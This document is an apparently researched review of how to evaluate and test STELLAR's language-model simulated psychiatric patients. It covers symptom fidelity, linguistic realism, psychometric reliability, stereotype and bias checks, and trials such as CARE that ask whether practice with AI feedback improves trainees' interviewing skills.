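The easiest test is to ask people whether a conversation seems real, but the answer depends heavily on who they are. A student who has met few patients may accept a slight caricature that an experienced psychiatrist would reject. *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education*, a review of work that mostly used human actors, distinguishes between validity and authenticity, which means that a rater cannot tell the portrayal from a real patient. Trainees' ratings are poor evidence of fidelity, but they are still worth collecting because students who find a patient unrealistic struggle to engage with the exercise.

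A detailed form can make experts' ratings more useful. Mohammadi and colleagues provide one for simulated mental health patients, with scores from 1 to 5 and a "cannot judge" option. One item covers whether the simulation preserves the important facts of the source case, including which relevant symptoms the patient does not have. Prompted patients often fail on this point. Raters need the source case to score this item, but STELLAR's composites have no single source, so the team would have to write a specification for each patient and give raters that instead.

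Some forms also mix fidelity with usefulness. Zhang and colleagues judged their steered patients partly with the Maastricht Assessment of Simulated Patients, a 2004 scale that covers both realism and a constructive setting for training. A suspicious patient who refuses to answer may be very realistic but teach a beginner little, so a shared standard should score fidelity and usefulness separately.

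### Scoring patients whose settings are hidden

A stricter test is to have clinicians interview a simulated patient without knowing its settings, score its symptoms and then compare the scores with the settings. Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2026) did this in *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, for a system that trains people to assess patients in drug trials. They used the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, on which a clinician scores ten symptoms from 0 to 6 each, for a total of up to 60.

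Their system picks a random score for each symptom and rejects implausible combinations, such as strong suicidal thoughts with little low mood. It puts the scores into a prompt with a life story and a cooperative or guarded manner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the replies, and a synthetic voice reads them aloud. Five clinicians who knew the scale well each interviewed the same four patients, whose total scores ranged from 14 (mild) to 39 (severe).

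On average, the clinicians scored each symptom 0.52 points above its setting. Most of these errors went in the same direction, so the total was off by an average of 5.8 points. Bossio Botero and colleagues call this clinically meaningful because it could move a patient into a different severity class. They suggest that the model may describe symptoms too vividly or may fail to distinguish neighbouring levels of severity, but their data don't show which explanation is right.

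The clinicians' total scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.99). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients rather than from rater disagreement and other noise. It does not measure accuracy, since five clinicians who all scored a patient six points too high would still agree perfectly.

The correlation also depends on which patients the researchers choose. If differences between patients contribute 90 units of variance and everything else contributes 10, the correlation is 90/100, or 0.90. If the same clinicians rated four patients who were all moderately depressed, differences between patients might contribute only 10 units. The correlation would drop to 10/20, or 0.50, even though the clinicians disagreed no more than before. Four patients spread from mild to severe are therefore a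 fairly easy test, and STELLAR promises much finer distinctions.

The clinicians also found the patient's language natural in 19 of the 20 interviews. In the other, they thought the patient talked too much for someone so depressed. They agreed in all 20 that the patient's behaviour matched its settings, but they had already seen the settings, which the researchers warn could have swayed them.

*A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), a preprint, described the clinicians' accuracy as high. The journal version calls it reasonable, which fits the numbers better. All five authors are affiliated with Brooklyn Health, the company that funded the study. The simulated patients had no faces, although the rating scale includes an item for visible sadness. Clinicians still agreed closely on that item, presumably based on the voice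 and the words, so the result doesn't show whether an avatar's expression would fit.

The calibration that STELLAR needs for its steering strengths could correct simulated patients who are always about six points too severe, but it can't help if a model puts patients in the wrong order. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models play five women from published case reports. Each report gave the woman's real score on a standard eating disorder questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 6. The table compares these scores with the models' average when the prompt contained the full case description.

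| Patient's diagnosis | Real score | Average of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 5.31 |
| Anorexia, binge-purge type | 4.30 | 5.48 |
| Binge eating and night eating | 3.60 | 5.36 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 4.98 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.92 |

The models portrayed the most severe case accurately but made all the others far too ill. They gave every patient nearly the maximum worry about weight and body shape, so the total score depended mostly on how strictly she dieted. As a result, the woman with anorexia scored higher than the woman with bulimia, and simply stretching or shifting the scores cannot restore the correct order. The models could also play a healthy person, who scored close to zero, but they could not produce the range in between, where much of a trainee's practice should take place.

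There were only five cases, and no human actors were asked to play the same women, so the exaggeration may not be unique to language models. Longer conversations didn't reduce it, and over nine exchanges it grew slightly in four of the five models tested.

### Comparing their language with people's

A severity score gives a developer little idea of what to fix in a conversation. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared the language of simulated patients with that of people in 1,398 conversations related to depression. The researchers ran seven language models in two existing simulator designs, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, using patient profiles drawn from the human conversations. Another language model played the counsellor.

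They measured five things: the length of replies, the variety of vocabulary, words associated with depression, the emotional tone of each message, and progress from being stuck in a problem to reflecting on it to a change of outlook. The table gives some of the largest differences. The last row is a count of hesitations, gloomy words and absolute terms such as "always" and "never".

| Measure | People | The 14 simulators |
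|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15–28 |
| Spread of vocabulary scores between conversations (standard deviation) | 23.8 | 6.9–9.8 |
| Markers of depression per 1,000 tokens | 23.6 | 5.6–22.3 |

The vocabulary score is the average number of words a speaker uses before repetition lowers the share of different words to 72%. People varied widely in how much they repeated themselves, while the simulated patients were nearly uniform. The score is a useful check on whether patients differ because it doesn't depend on a questionnaire.

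Simulated patients also recovered too fast. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of real people were stuck in their problem, but simulated patients began to leave that stage around the third turn and sounded much more positive by the fourth. They rarely sent a neutral message, whereas 30 to 50% of real people were neutral at any turn. A trainee who practised on these patients might conclude that a few kind remarks can relieve depression.

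The combined scores ran from 33 to 62 out of 100, and a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, came first. Patient-Ψ beat Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models, so the design seems to matter more than the size of the model. But a standard couldn't use 62 as a pass mark, because the researchers set the vocabulary scale so that the worst simulator in the comparison scored zero. Adding an even worse one would raise the other simulators' scores even if their patients stayed the same.

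To check the ranking, Hoang and colleagues asked 20 mental health professionals which of two simulated conversations was more like a real patient's. The majority agreed with the benchmark 92% of the time, a kappa of 0.82, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, the researchers compared only simulators at least four places apart in the ranking, and the professionals agreed much less with one another (0.43 on the same scale). They also saw only the first three patient messages from each conversation, which is too little to confirm that the simulated patients recovered too fast or were too alike.

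The human conversations were imperfect too. Some were acted, and 923 of the 1,398 were chats in which crowdworkers sought or gave support. Chat messages tend to be short, so the gap in length might be smaller for spoken interviews. The PNC interviews are a better source of comparison for STELLAR, but it would need to fit its conceptors without some of them, to avoid testing its patients against the speech used to build them.

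*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that some models reply about as briefly as human actors do. The study gave ten models the clinician's side of 21 conversations with actors who played patients with breathing problems. The actors averaged 12.9 words per turn, GPT-4o 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, but Mixtral averaged 89.7. All ten models used too few interjections, including fillers and hesitations, and kept too closely to the question. No model was the most humanlike on every measure.

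Giving every model the same questions makes the comparison fair, but it means the clinician never reacts to the simulated patient's answers. Even if a model's answer is alarming, the next question still follows from the actor's reply. This method is therefore better for testing single answers than a whole interview.

### Reliability and the way symptoms group together

Tyler Moore's role in STELLAR is to set psychometric benchmarks, which are statistical checks that psychologists usually apply to questionnaires. One is reliability, which means that a measurement gives consistent results. Reliability isn't enough, because consistent results can still be wrong. When Haase and colleagues repeated each simulation up to 50 times, 30% of the answers to individual questions never changed, yet the scores were mostly too high.

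Another form of reliability, internal consistency, asks whether the questions on a form agree with one another. Its usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

where K is the number of questions. Suppose a simulator produces three patients on the PHQ-9. The mild one answers 1 to all nine questions, the moderate one 2 and the severe one 3. Each item has a variance of 2/3, so the nine variances add up to 6. The totals are 9, 18 and 27, with a variance of 54. Alpha is then 9/8 × (1 − 6/54) = 1, a perfect score for three complete stereotypes. Moore should therefore look for an alpha close to that of real patients, rather than the highest possible one.

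A more demanding check is whether simulated patients have the same factor structure as real participants, meaning that their symptoms group into the same dimensions, such as the PNC's fear and psychosis. Moore could put simulated patients through the GOASSESS interview, code their answers as "yes" or "no", and fit the model already fitted to the cohort. The simulator would fail this check if, for example, sadness depended partly on anxious-misery in real participants but only on general distress in simulated ones.

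This would take hundreds of interviews at least, so a program would have to conduct most of them. The results would also need careful reading, because the three stereotypes above fit a single dimension perfectly. *The Average Patient* also describes the opposite problem, in which artificial answers from a one-dimensional statistical model varied as much as real people's, but bodily and emotional symptoms no longer formed separate groups.

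*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) applied several such checks to 28,800 simulated assessments from four inexpensive models. Each prompt gave a person's race, gender identity, income level and relationship status. Individually, the results looked sound. American rules for diagnosing depression require low mood or loss of interest, and only 2.7% of the simulated people with high scores had neither, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

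As a population, the simulated patients were wrong in several ways. Their average scores on an eight-item version of the PHQ-9 were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with a national survey. Using the most recent survey, in which Americans reported more depression, narrowed the gaps but closed none. The links between symptoms also varied by demographic group, so the simulation could pass a check on the whole population but fail for some groups.

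About a third of the simulated people moved to a different severity category when Keough ran the same prompt again. This is a fault if the prompt represents one particular patient, because a trainee who returns to that patient should not find a different illness. But if the prompt specifies only race, gender and income, some variation is right, since people who share those traits should still differ. STELLAR will need to run one patient many times to check for consistency, and run many patients once each to check that they vary.

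### How much variety can steering add?

The information limit from *The Average Patient* extends to a steered patient with one more term, for the steering setting D:

H(X) ≤ H(Π) + H(D) + Σ H(X_k | Π, D)

As before, H is variety measured in bits, X is the patient's answers, X_k is a single answer, and Π is the persona. This extension comes from reasoning about the formula, not from an experiment. The table shows the most that different settings could contribute.

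| What the trainer chooses | Number of choices | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| One severity dial with 4 positions | 4 | 2 bits |
| One severity dial with 100 positions | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Four symptom dials with 4 positions each | 256 | 8 bits |
| The symptom pattern of one of 9,421 PNC participants | up to 9,421 | 13.2 bits |

A dial with 100 positions varies only how ill the patient is. If a trainer asks for ten patients at the same position, H(D) is zero for that group, so the ten can differ only through their personas or by chance, as they would without steering.

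Several dials help more, because two patients can be equally ill in different ways. A symptom pattern from a real interview helps even more, because it also records which symptoms are absent and which occur together. The true figure would be below 13.2 bits, because many healthy participants gave the same answers and a model may not use all of its input. Steering could even reduce the last term in the formula, because weakening directions that aren't typical of a group might shrink chance differences between patients.

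The team could test this by fixing the dial, generating 100 patients and comparing them with 100 real people of the same severity.

### Respect, stereotypes and lived experience

None of these measures can determine whether a portrayal is respectful. STELLAR gives that question to its Lived Experience Integration Team. Rachel Gordon, whose films deal with stigma, race, motherhood and mental health, co-chairs it. Monica Calkins helps run it and leads the surveys and focus groups, for which the project is hiring a coordinator. NYU hasn't published the questions, the number of participants or how they will be chosen. Raquel Gur told Scheffler that these reviewers can help the team ask whether an interaction feels respectful and attentive to experiences that people often miss.

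Reviewers who have been ill, or whose relatives have, may notice things that clinicians don't, because patients choose what to tell a clinician. Someone who has had psychosis may remember what they left out and why, and a parent may know how their child talked at home in the week before a crisis. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) acknowledges that professionals and peer supporters shaped all of its scenarios, which may not match how people with these problems would describe them, and that most of the scenarios reflect Western mental health care. The paper recommends letting people with lived experience contribute their own stories.

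Medical educators have met a similar problem with human actors. *Developing Disability-Focused Pre-Health and Health Professions Curricula* strongly recommends that disabled people play disabled patients, because other actors tend towards stereotypes. A language model can't have the experience it portrays, so the only equivalent for simulated patients is to involve people who have that experience.

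A reviewer who reads one case at a time can miss even blatant stereotypes. *Almost Clinical* (2026) examined artificial mental health records in which the patient's ethnicity varied. Llama mentioned marijuana 25 times in stories about White British patients and 1,189 times in stories about Afro-Caribbean patients. The Afro-Caribbean stories came in two versions, so there may have been twice as many of them, but even then the rate per story would be more than 20 times as high. With Mistral, the counts were 26 and 77. A single Afro-Caribbean patient who smokes marijuana is plausible, so only a count across many patients reveals the pattern.

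In the questionnaire scores, by contrast, Keough found that two models shrank the gaps in depression between Black, Hispanic and White Americans, and the other two removed or reversed them. Keough suggests that racial bias might appear in the stories a model writes rather than in its scores, but leaves the question open. The STELLAR team would have to check both the stories and the scores, because erasing a real difference can mislead trainees, just as inventing one can.

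Some developers try to prevent stereotypes in advance. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes choosing a patient's culture independently of the diagnosis, requiring variation within each culture, and rejecting scenarios that reviewers considered caricatures. However, the developers did not match reviewers to the cultures they reviewed. An outsider can catch a crude stereotype but may well miss a phrase or family relationship that someone from that culture would find absurd.

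There is some evidence that people with lived experience improve clinical education. *Partnering With Lived Experience Experts to Co‐Design and Co‐Facilitate Trauma‐Informed Practice Training* cites studies in which learning from them reduced stigma and increased empathy. In one study, students knew significantly more about recovery after attending workshops that people with lived experience had helped design and teach.

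That evidence concerns people who teach students in person, and reviewing software is a different job. *The impact of expert by experience involvement in teaching* (Kerry, Collett and Gunn, 2023) audited a clinical psychology doctorate in England and found that its records of this teaching lacked detail. *Lived experience inclusion in psychology education* (Johnston and Gullifer, 2025) surveyed 32 psychology educators in Australia, more than half of whom drew on lived experience in their teaching. Nearly two thirds had such experience themselves, so the survey probably attracted people who already valued it. The main barriers they reported were a lack of resources, doubts about relevance and concerns about safety at work. Safety matters for STELLAR too, because its reviewers may have to review simulated suicidal crises that resemble their own.

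A respectful portrayal also need not be flattering. *SSR* (2026) presents a method that gives simulated patients unspoken thoughts in which they stigmatize themselves for being ill. Some real patients think this way, and a trainee should learn to notice it. A clinician might approve such a patient as accurate while a reviewer with depression finds it demeaning, and averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. The team would do better to report the two judgments separately and decide in advance who can reject a simulated patient.

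## Whether practice with simulated patients improves skills

STELLAR's main aim is to make trainees better interviewers, but a trainee could practise with a very lifelike simulated patient without improving. Nobody has published a test of what trainees learn from STELLAR. The closest evidence comes from training with actors and from a few studies of other language models that play patients.

### What trainees learn from actors and repeated practice

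The largest review of simulation for training doctors in psychiatry is Piot, Dechartres and colleagues' *Simulation in Psychiatry for Medical Doctors*. According to *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education*, the review covered 163 studies. Two thirds measured attitudes and a third measured skills or knowledge, but only about a tenth measured behaviour at work or benefits to patients. In the 27 randomised trials that could be pooled, trainees who used simulation did better immediately afterwards on attitudes, skills, knowledge and behaviour. Three months later, the effect was large for behaviour but small for skills and benefits to patients, though few trials followed anyone that long.

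A study that reports only clinicians' confidence in their skills is poor evidence that patients will benefit. *Where it all begins* cites research in which therapists' ratings of their own basic skills had no association with how their patients fared. Ratings by trained observers had a small association.

Some psychotherapy teachers now use deliberate practice, in which a trainee works on one narrow skill just beyond their present ability, gets immediate feedback from a coach, and repeats the exercise until the skill improves. *The influence of deliberate practice on skill performance in therapeutic practice* (2024) found nine reports of randomised trials, with 36 to 109 participants each. Deliberate practice beat more passive teaching, such as lectures and videos, in all of them. Only two followed participants up. In one, both groups had lost some skill after four months, but the deliberate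 practice group was still ahead. In the other, the deliberate practice group was still better at getting clients to disclose difficult experiences after five weeks. The reviewers had at least some concerns about bias in every trial.

Evidence on whether practice helps patients is weaker. *A systematic review of deliberate practice in psychotherapy* (2025) found the evidence too preliminary to show whether the method affects the results of therapy. Only three of its 20 studies met the current definition of deliberate practice.

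Deliberate practice always includes feedback, so these trials can't separate the benefit of feedback from that of practice. A trial of simulated patients was designed to separate the two.

### The CARE trial

CARE is a website where novice counsellors practise by exchanging text messages with simulated patients. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* reports a randomised trial with 94 people in the United States and Britain who had less than a year of counselling experience. Each took part in one 75-minute session.

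GPT-4o played three simulated patients, following rules that experienced counsellors had helped to write. Each participant began with a five-minute tutorial and a ten-minute chat with a man who felt lonely after the holidays. They then spent 20 minutes with a veteran who wanted to see his children again, and ten minutes with a young adult who had low mood and family problems.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to have the middle chat with or without feedback. In the feedback group, a second language model commented on each reply after the participant sent it. The model pointed out strengths or explained what to improve, and suggested an alternative reply.

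Automatic classifiers then labelled every reply in the first and last chats. The table shows how the share of each kind of reply changed between the two, in percentage points, with Cohen's d in brackets.

| Kind of reply | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
| Strong reflection of what the patient said | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
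| Strong question | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Unhelpful suggestion | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare results from different scales:

d = average difference / standard deviation

For empathy, the two groups' average changes differed by 15 points, and individual changes had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was roughly 0.72. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the changes follow a normal distribution, a random member of the feedback group would have a better change than a random member of the other group about 69% of the time.

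The trial clearly shows a benefit from feedback only for empathy. The paper also describes the feedback group's gains in reflections and questions as significant, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.018. But the researchers planned 21 comparisons, and assuming they used the usual 5% threshold, neither gain is significant after the correction they chose for that number. The two groups also didn't differ reliably on either skill. An improvement in one group and none in the other can easily arise by chance when the true effects are similar.

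The changes over time are also hard to interpret because every participant met the same three patients in the same order. A change between the first and last chats could reflect the different patient as well as the training. The last patient was less open about feelings, which would prompt most people to ask more questions. The comparison between groups avoids this problem, because both groups met that patient.

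Participants who practised without feedback also became more confident in the skills they use to explore a patient's feelings, such as listening and asking open questions. Their confidence rose by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale (d = 0.44) while their empathy fell, so measuring only confidence would have made this practice look successful.

### Why empathy may have fallen

The researchers think participants learned from how the patients reacted. CARE's patients had instructions to doubt any advice, so participants who offered solutions met visible reluctance and had a reason to stop. But the patients did not respond differently when participants showed empathy. If "That sounds lonely" and "When did you last call your parents?" got the same guarded answer, participants would have no reason to prefer the first.

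Both groups cut unhelpful suggestions by almost the same amount, with or without feedback, which fits this account. However, the trial did not compare responsive patients with unresponsive ones, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. The researchers also note that the less open patient in the last chat may have led participants to gather facts at the expense of empathy. That could explain a fall in the practice-alone group but not the 15-point gap between groups.

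Ratings of realism did not reveal the problem. At least 88 of the 94 participants rated each of the three patients 5 or more out of 7 for authenticity. However, one participant with experience of substance-use work noticed that the patient politely refused every suggestion, whereas most real people would eventually agree just to end the discussion.

The way the researchers scored empathy may also exaggerate the benefit of feedback. They used classifiers trained on much the same expert-annotated conversations that some of them and other colleagues had earlier used to train the feedback model. A participant who learned to write in the style the feedback preferred would tend to score well, whether or not a patient would have found the reply comforting. Participants who saw more of the model's empathetic alternatives did score higher on empathy afterwards. Independent counsellors who didn't know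 each participant's group could have checked this, but human experts labelled only a tenth of the transcripts, mainly to tune and test the classifiers.

The trial had no group without practice, so it cannot show that 20 minutes of practice with feedback is better than none. It also had no follow-up and did not involve real patients or speech. The scenarios deliberately avoided suicidal thoughts, which psychiatric trainees must learn to ask about.

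Some participants found the feedback discouraging or wrong. One received criticism on six of seven replies and began to doubt that any reply would avoid it. The participant with substance-use experience objected that the model kept recommending empathy when the children's safety should have come first. This could be a serious fault in a psychiatric interview, because a trainee sometimes has to interrupt a sympathetic conversation to find out whether someone is in danger.

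### Five weeks in a psychotherapy course

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of CARE with 25 doctoral students on a psychotherapy course. The students now spoke aloud to the simulated patients. One patient minimised her suicidal thoughts, and another declared romantic feelings for the therapist.

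The study was a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person repeatedly rather than once, as an ordinary trial does. After every practice session, the program chose one of four review activities at random. Students received a median of seven assignments over the five weeks. Because each student could try several activities, the researchers could compare the activities with far fewer people than an ordinary trial would need. But this design measures the immediate effect of an activity, not the result of using it for a whole course.

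The activities differed in whether students saw AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on individual replies. After the review, students rated how valuable the practice had been on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Review activity | Average rating | Difference from the first row (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole session, no feedback | 4.61 | – |
| Individual replies, no feedback | 4.06 | −0.55 (−2.18 to 1.08) |
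| Whole session, AI feedback | 4.66 | +0.05 (−0.91 to 1.02) |
| Individual replies, AI feedback | 5.90 | +1.29 (0.29 to 2.29) |

In the best-rated activity, students compared their own reply with the model's alternative, considered how the patient might have answered, and wrote a new version. Of 17 written reflections, 10 combined the student's words with the model's, five adopted the model's alternative unchanged and two kept the student's original reply.

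However, students rarely did the written work. They completed the work on individual replies in 16 of 88 sessions and the work on the whole session in one of 48. The rating therefore mostly reflects having the activity available. Students also rated only 91 of their 171 practice sessions, and a software fault affected 48% of the whole-session reflections the program assigned. When Louie and colleagues reran the analysis with the affected cases included, the advantage of the best-rated activity shrank slightly, to 1.00.

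The activity students liked best did not measurably improve their skills. In their next session, their use of strong questions fell by 0.129 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to −0.01), or about 13 percentage points if the measure is a share of replies, as in the first trial. Feedback with a whole-session reflection slightly increased unhelpful suggestions. Neither activity significantly affected empathy or reflections.

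Louie and colleagues suggest that students were trying out techniques the classifiers couldn't detect. This is plausible, because the course taught students how to repair a strained relationship with a patient, while the classifiers scored basic listening skills. The result could also be due to chance, since the analysis compared three activities with the baseline on four skills, and 12 such tests would produce 0.6 false positives on average. Either way, the trial is evidence that students value a certain kind of review, but it isn't evidence that they learn more from it.

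### Studies closer to psychiatric interviewing

Counsellors mostly need to listen and support, while a trainee psychiatrist must also establish which symptoms a patient has and how dangerous those symptoms are. Evidence on this kind of interview is more limited. Kilincel, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-enhanced virtual patients for psychiatric interview training*, found ten studies with about 450 learners and rated only two as having a low risk of bias. They conclude that AI-enhanced virtual patients appear to be effective, but these studies can't support that conclusion.

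Several of the ten studies used scripted characters that predate modern language models, and several had no comparison group. The analysis of confidence combines one study of confidence with one of empathy and a qualitative study of 15 nursing students, which has no obvious score to pool. Kilincel and colleagues also appear to describe at least one study incorrectly, listing a Spanish study as a trial with 40 medical trainees. The paper they seem to mean, *Using AI-Based Virtual Simulated Patients for Training in Psychopathological Interviewing* (García-Torres, Fernández and colleagues, 2025), analysed 156 psychology students' perceptions of 1,832 interviews.

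The controlled studies in the review are more informative, though none is conclusive. In a Japanese study of 145 medical students, those who practised with GPT scored 28.1 on an interviewing exam, compared with 27.1 for an earlier group who had not. The difference was statistically significant, but the exam covered medical interviewing in general, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a randomised trial, 64 clinicians talked to a virtual suicidal patient, and empathy improved among those who had started with little. The study most similar to STELLAR involved 60 psychology trainees, some of whom interviewed a psychiatric patient played by ChatGPT. The review reports better interview reasoning in that group but gives no scores.

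Other recent work mainly measures what students think. Hassoulas, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Simulated Virtual Patient Platform*, had Cardiff medical students interview a simulated patient with psychosis and asked about their confidence before and after. STELLAR also plans to simulate psychosis, but given the CARE trial, a rise in confidence is not convincing evidence that skills have improved.

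### A patient who reacts to the trainee

If the CARE researchers are right, controlling a simulated patient's symptoms is not enough. Steering at the same strength throughout an interview changes every reply in the same way, whatever the trainee says. The language model can still react to the conversation, as GPT-4o could in CARE, but steering does not ensure that it reacts as a patient would. STELLAR could simulate moderate depression accurately and still produce a patient who opens up as much to a curt interviewer as to a kind one.

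One remedy is to adjust the patient at every turn, as Sabour and colleagues did using an estimate of the patient's trust in the therapist. *EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to guide a simulated patient who has just heard bad news about advanced cancer. After each exchange, this model estimates the patient's emotional intensity and composure, then sets a target for the next reply. STELLAR could use a similar model to vary its steering strength, for example by slightly reducing a patient's guardedness after a sympathetic question.

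Wu and colleagues had a language model score how strongly the patients showed emotions such as shock and fear. With GPT-4o-mini as the patient, the score for emotional breakdown rose from 2.00 to 3.52 out of 5. This doesn't show that the patients reacted properly, because a patient who broke down regardless of what the doctor said would also score highly.

In a better test, researchers would stop an interview at one point and continue it in two ways, once with a kind reply from the trainee and once with a curt one. They would repeat each version many times and count how often the patient discloses something new. If the patient does so 60% of the time after either reply, trainees have no reason to be kind, whereas rates of 55% after the kind reply and 25% after the curt one would give them something to learn from. The gap should not be too wide either, since simulated patients already tend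 to recover too quickly, and trainees might conclude that one warm sentence is enough to get a patient to disclose anything.

A simulated patient should react to more than kindness. A suspicious patient might say less when pressed, and a tired one might agree with a leading question to get it over with. A patient who ignores a vague hint about suicide might answer a direct question honestly.

The team is unlikely to learn from the Philadelphia interviews how real patients react to poor interviewing, because the trained interviewers probably asked few clumsy questions. Recordings of trainees with actors or consenting patients would be more useful. People who have been interviewed badly could also judge whether a simulated patient's reaction is believable.

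### STELLAR's feedback and readiness study

New York University has not published what STELLAR's automated feedback will assess or when trainees will see it. The two CARE trials support including feedback, and the classroom trial suggests asking trainees to compare specific replies with alternatives.

Detailed comments are also the least reliable part of automated feedback. *Enhancing Psychiatry Training Using an Agentic AI Simulated Consultation Tool* (Rueda, Al-Shamali and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient and an automatic rater built for Canadian psychiatry residents. Nine residents and five members of the research team interviewed the patient, then presented the case to the rater, which scored them on a form that Canadian programmes already use. The rater's agreement with two psychiatrists was poor on individual items (intraclass correlations of 0.25 to 0.49). For the residents,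 agreement on whole sections of the form was good to excellent (0.89 to 0.93), although the rater was harsher than both psychiatrists. Such a rater might correctly tell a resident that their risk assessment was weak but give the wrong reason.

STELLAR could avoid some of this uncertainty because the program will have a record of which symptoms the trainer has switched on. If a patient hears voices and the trainee never asks about them, the feedback can report the omission as a fact. It can also compare the trainee's estimate of severity with the level set for the patient. Both depend on calibration that STELLAR still has to do, and on the patient disclosing the symptom when a trainee asks properly. A model or a supervisor would still have to judge the trainee's manner.

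New York University has not published the design of the planned readiness study either. The study's full name, "trainee-tool-trainer implementation readiness study", suggests that it will examine whether trainees and trainers can use the tool and would want to. It could show, for instance, that trainers don't understand the symptom controls or can't fit the sessions into a course.

A study of whether people approve of a training tool would not show that anyone learns from it. In the CARE trial, 72% of participants thought the AI feedback was ready for counsellors in training, although some had noticed contradictions in it. Trainers can also approve of a tool because it saves them time.

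### What a trial would need to show

Wellcome's ban on deployment still allows a controlled study with consenting trainees. A convincing study would randomly assign them to their usual training, to STELLAR, or to simulated patients prompted with full symptom profiles. The last two groups would receive the same feedback.

Each trainee would interview unfamiliar actors before and after training. Clinicians who didn't know the trainee's group would rate recordings of the interviews. They could check whether the trainee found the main symptoms, judged their severity correctly, asked about suicide and treated the person with respect. The trainees would repeat the interviews several months later, because skills can fade.

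The number of trainees depends on the size of the effect. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, the number needed in each group is about

n = 16/d²

Detecting an effect as large as CARE's effect on empathy (0.72) would require about 31 trainees per group. An effect of 0.4 would require 100, and one of 0.2 would require 400. Measuring trainees' skills beforehand reduces these numbers somewhat. STELLAR could plausibly recruit enough people to test whether practice with feedback is better than usual training. The difference between practising with steered patients and with prompted ones is likely to be much smaller, and recruiting 400 trainee clinicians per group is unrealistic for a two-year project.

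The program could randomise each session instead of each trainee, which would require fewer people. For every session, it would assign the trainee a steered or a prompted patient at random, without saying which, and test how accurately the trainee assessed that patient's symptoms. However, trainees would carry what they learned from one kind of patient into sessions with the other, so this method would tend to underestimate a lasting advantage of either kind.

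The hardest test is whether the training benefits real patients. The protocol for *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* describes a randomised trial that follows trainees into their outpatient work to see whether better interpersonal skills improve the therapy they give. An earlier trial, *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome*, randomised 67 trainees and 114 patients with depression, so research on this scale is possible. STELLAR trains people to assess patients rather than treat them, so an equivalent test would be for an experienced clinician to interview the trainee's patients separately and compare the two assessments. The patients could also say whether the trainee had listened.

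## Using simulated patients to test diagnostic software

Wellcome's summary of STELLAR includes testing language-based diagnostic tools before clinics use them, as well as training clinicians. New York University adds that the tests will look for bias by sex or gender, age, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and language proficiency, but it does not name the tools. Wellcome's ban on deployment restricts this testing less than it restricts training, because a program can assess a simulated patient without involving a trainee or a hospital.

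### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a tool underestimates depression in people who speak English as a second language. Using recordings, the developer would compare native and second-language speakers who are equally depressed. But the two groups would probably also differ in age, income, recent troubles and how much they told the interviewer, and any of these could explain a gap in scores.

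A developer can keep a simulated patient's history, symptoms and severity the same, change only the language proficiency, and run the tool on both versions as often as needed. Recordings don't allow this comparison, because one person can't give the same interview as a member of two different groups.

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) made a similar comparison with written cases in *Same Illness, Different Voice*. They had a language model retell the patient cases from 1,000 exam questions in three voices: a clinician's summary, an account that focused on money and work, and one that drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Three doctors checked 100 of the cases and found no medical fact missing or altered. Twelve language models then answered the questions. On average, they got 63.5% right from the clinical version, compared with 54.6% and 53.1% from the other two.

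In one case, the clinical version reported no hallucinations, while the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models chose the correct type of dementia from the clinical version, but eight chose a different type, known for causing hallucinations, from the patient's own account.

Besides differing in voice, the patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical versions, and most added a medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The gap barely varied with length or the number of additions, but Singh and colleagues don't conclude that voice alone caused it. They also caution against treating the voices as accurate portrayals of real communities. STELLAR will also have difficulty changing one thing while keeping everything else fixed.

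### Equal scores at equal severity

A fair tool need not give every group the same average score, because some groups may be more ill than others. It should, however, treat equally ill people alike:

P(score | severity, group) = P(score | severity)

The right-hand side is the probability of each score among people with a given true severity. The equation means that once you know how ill someone is, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with tests made for humans, gives the general definition and attributes it to Meredith (1993).

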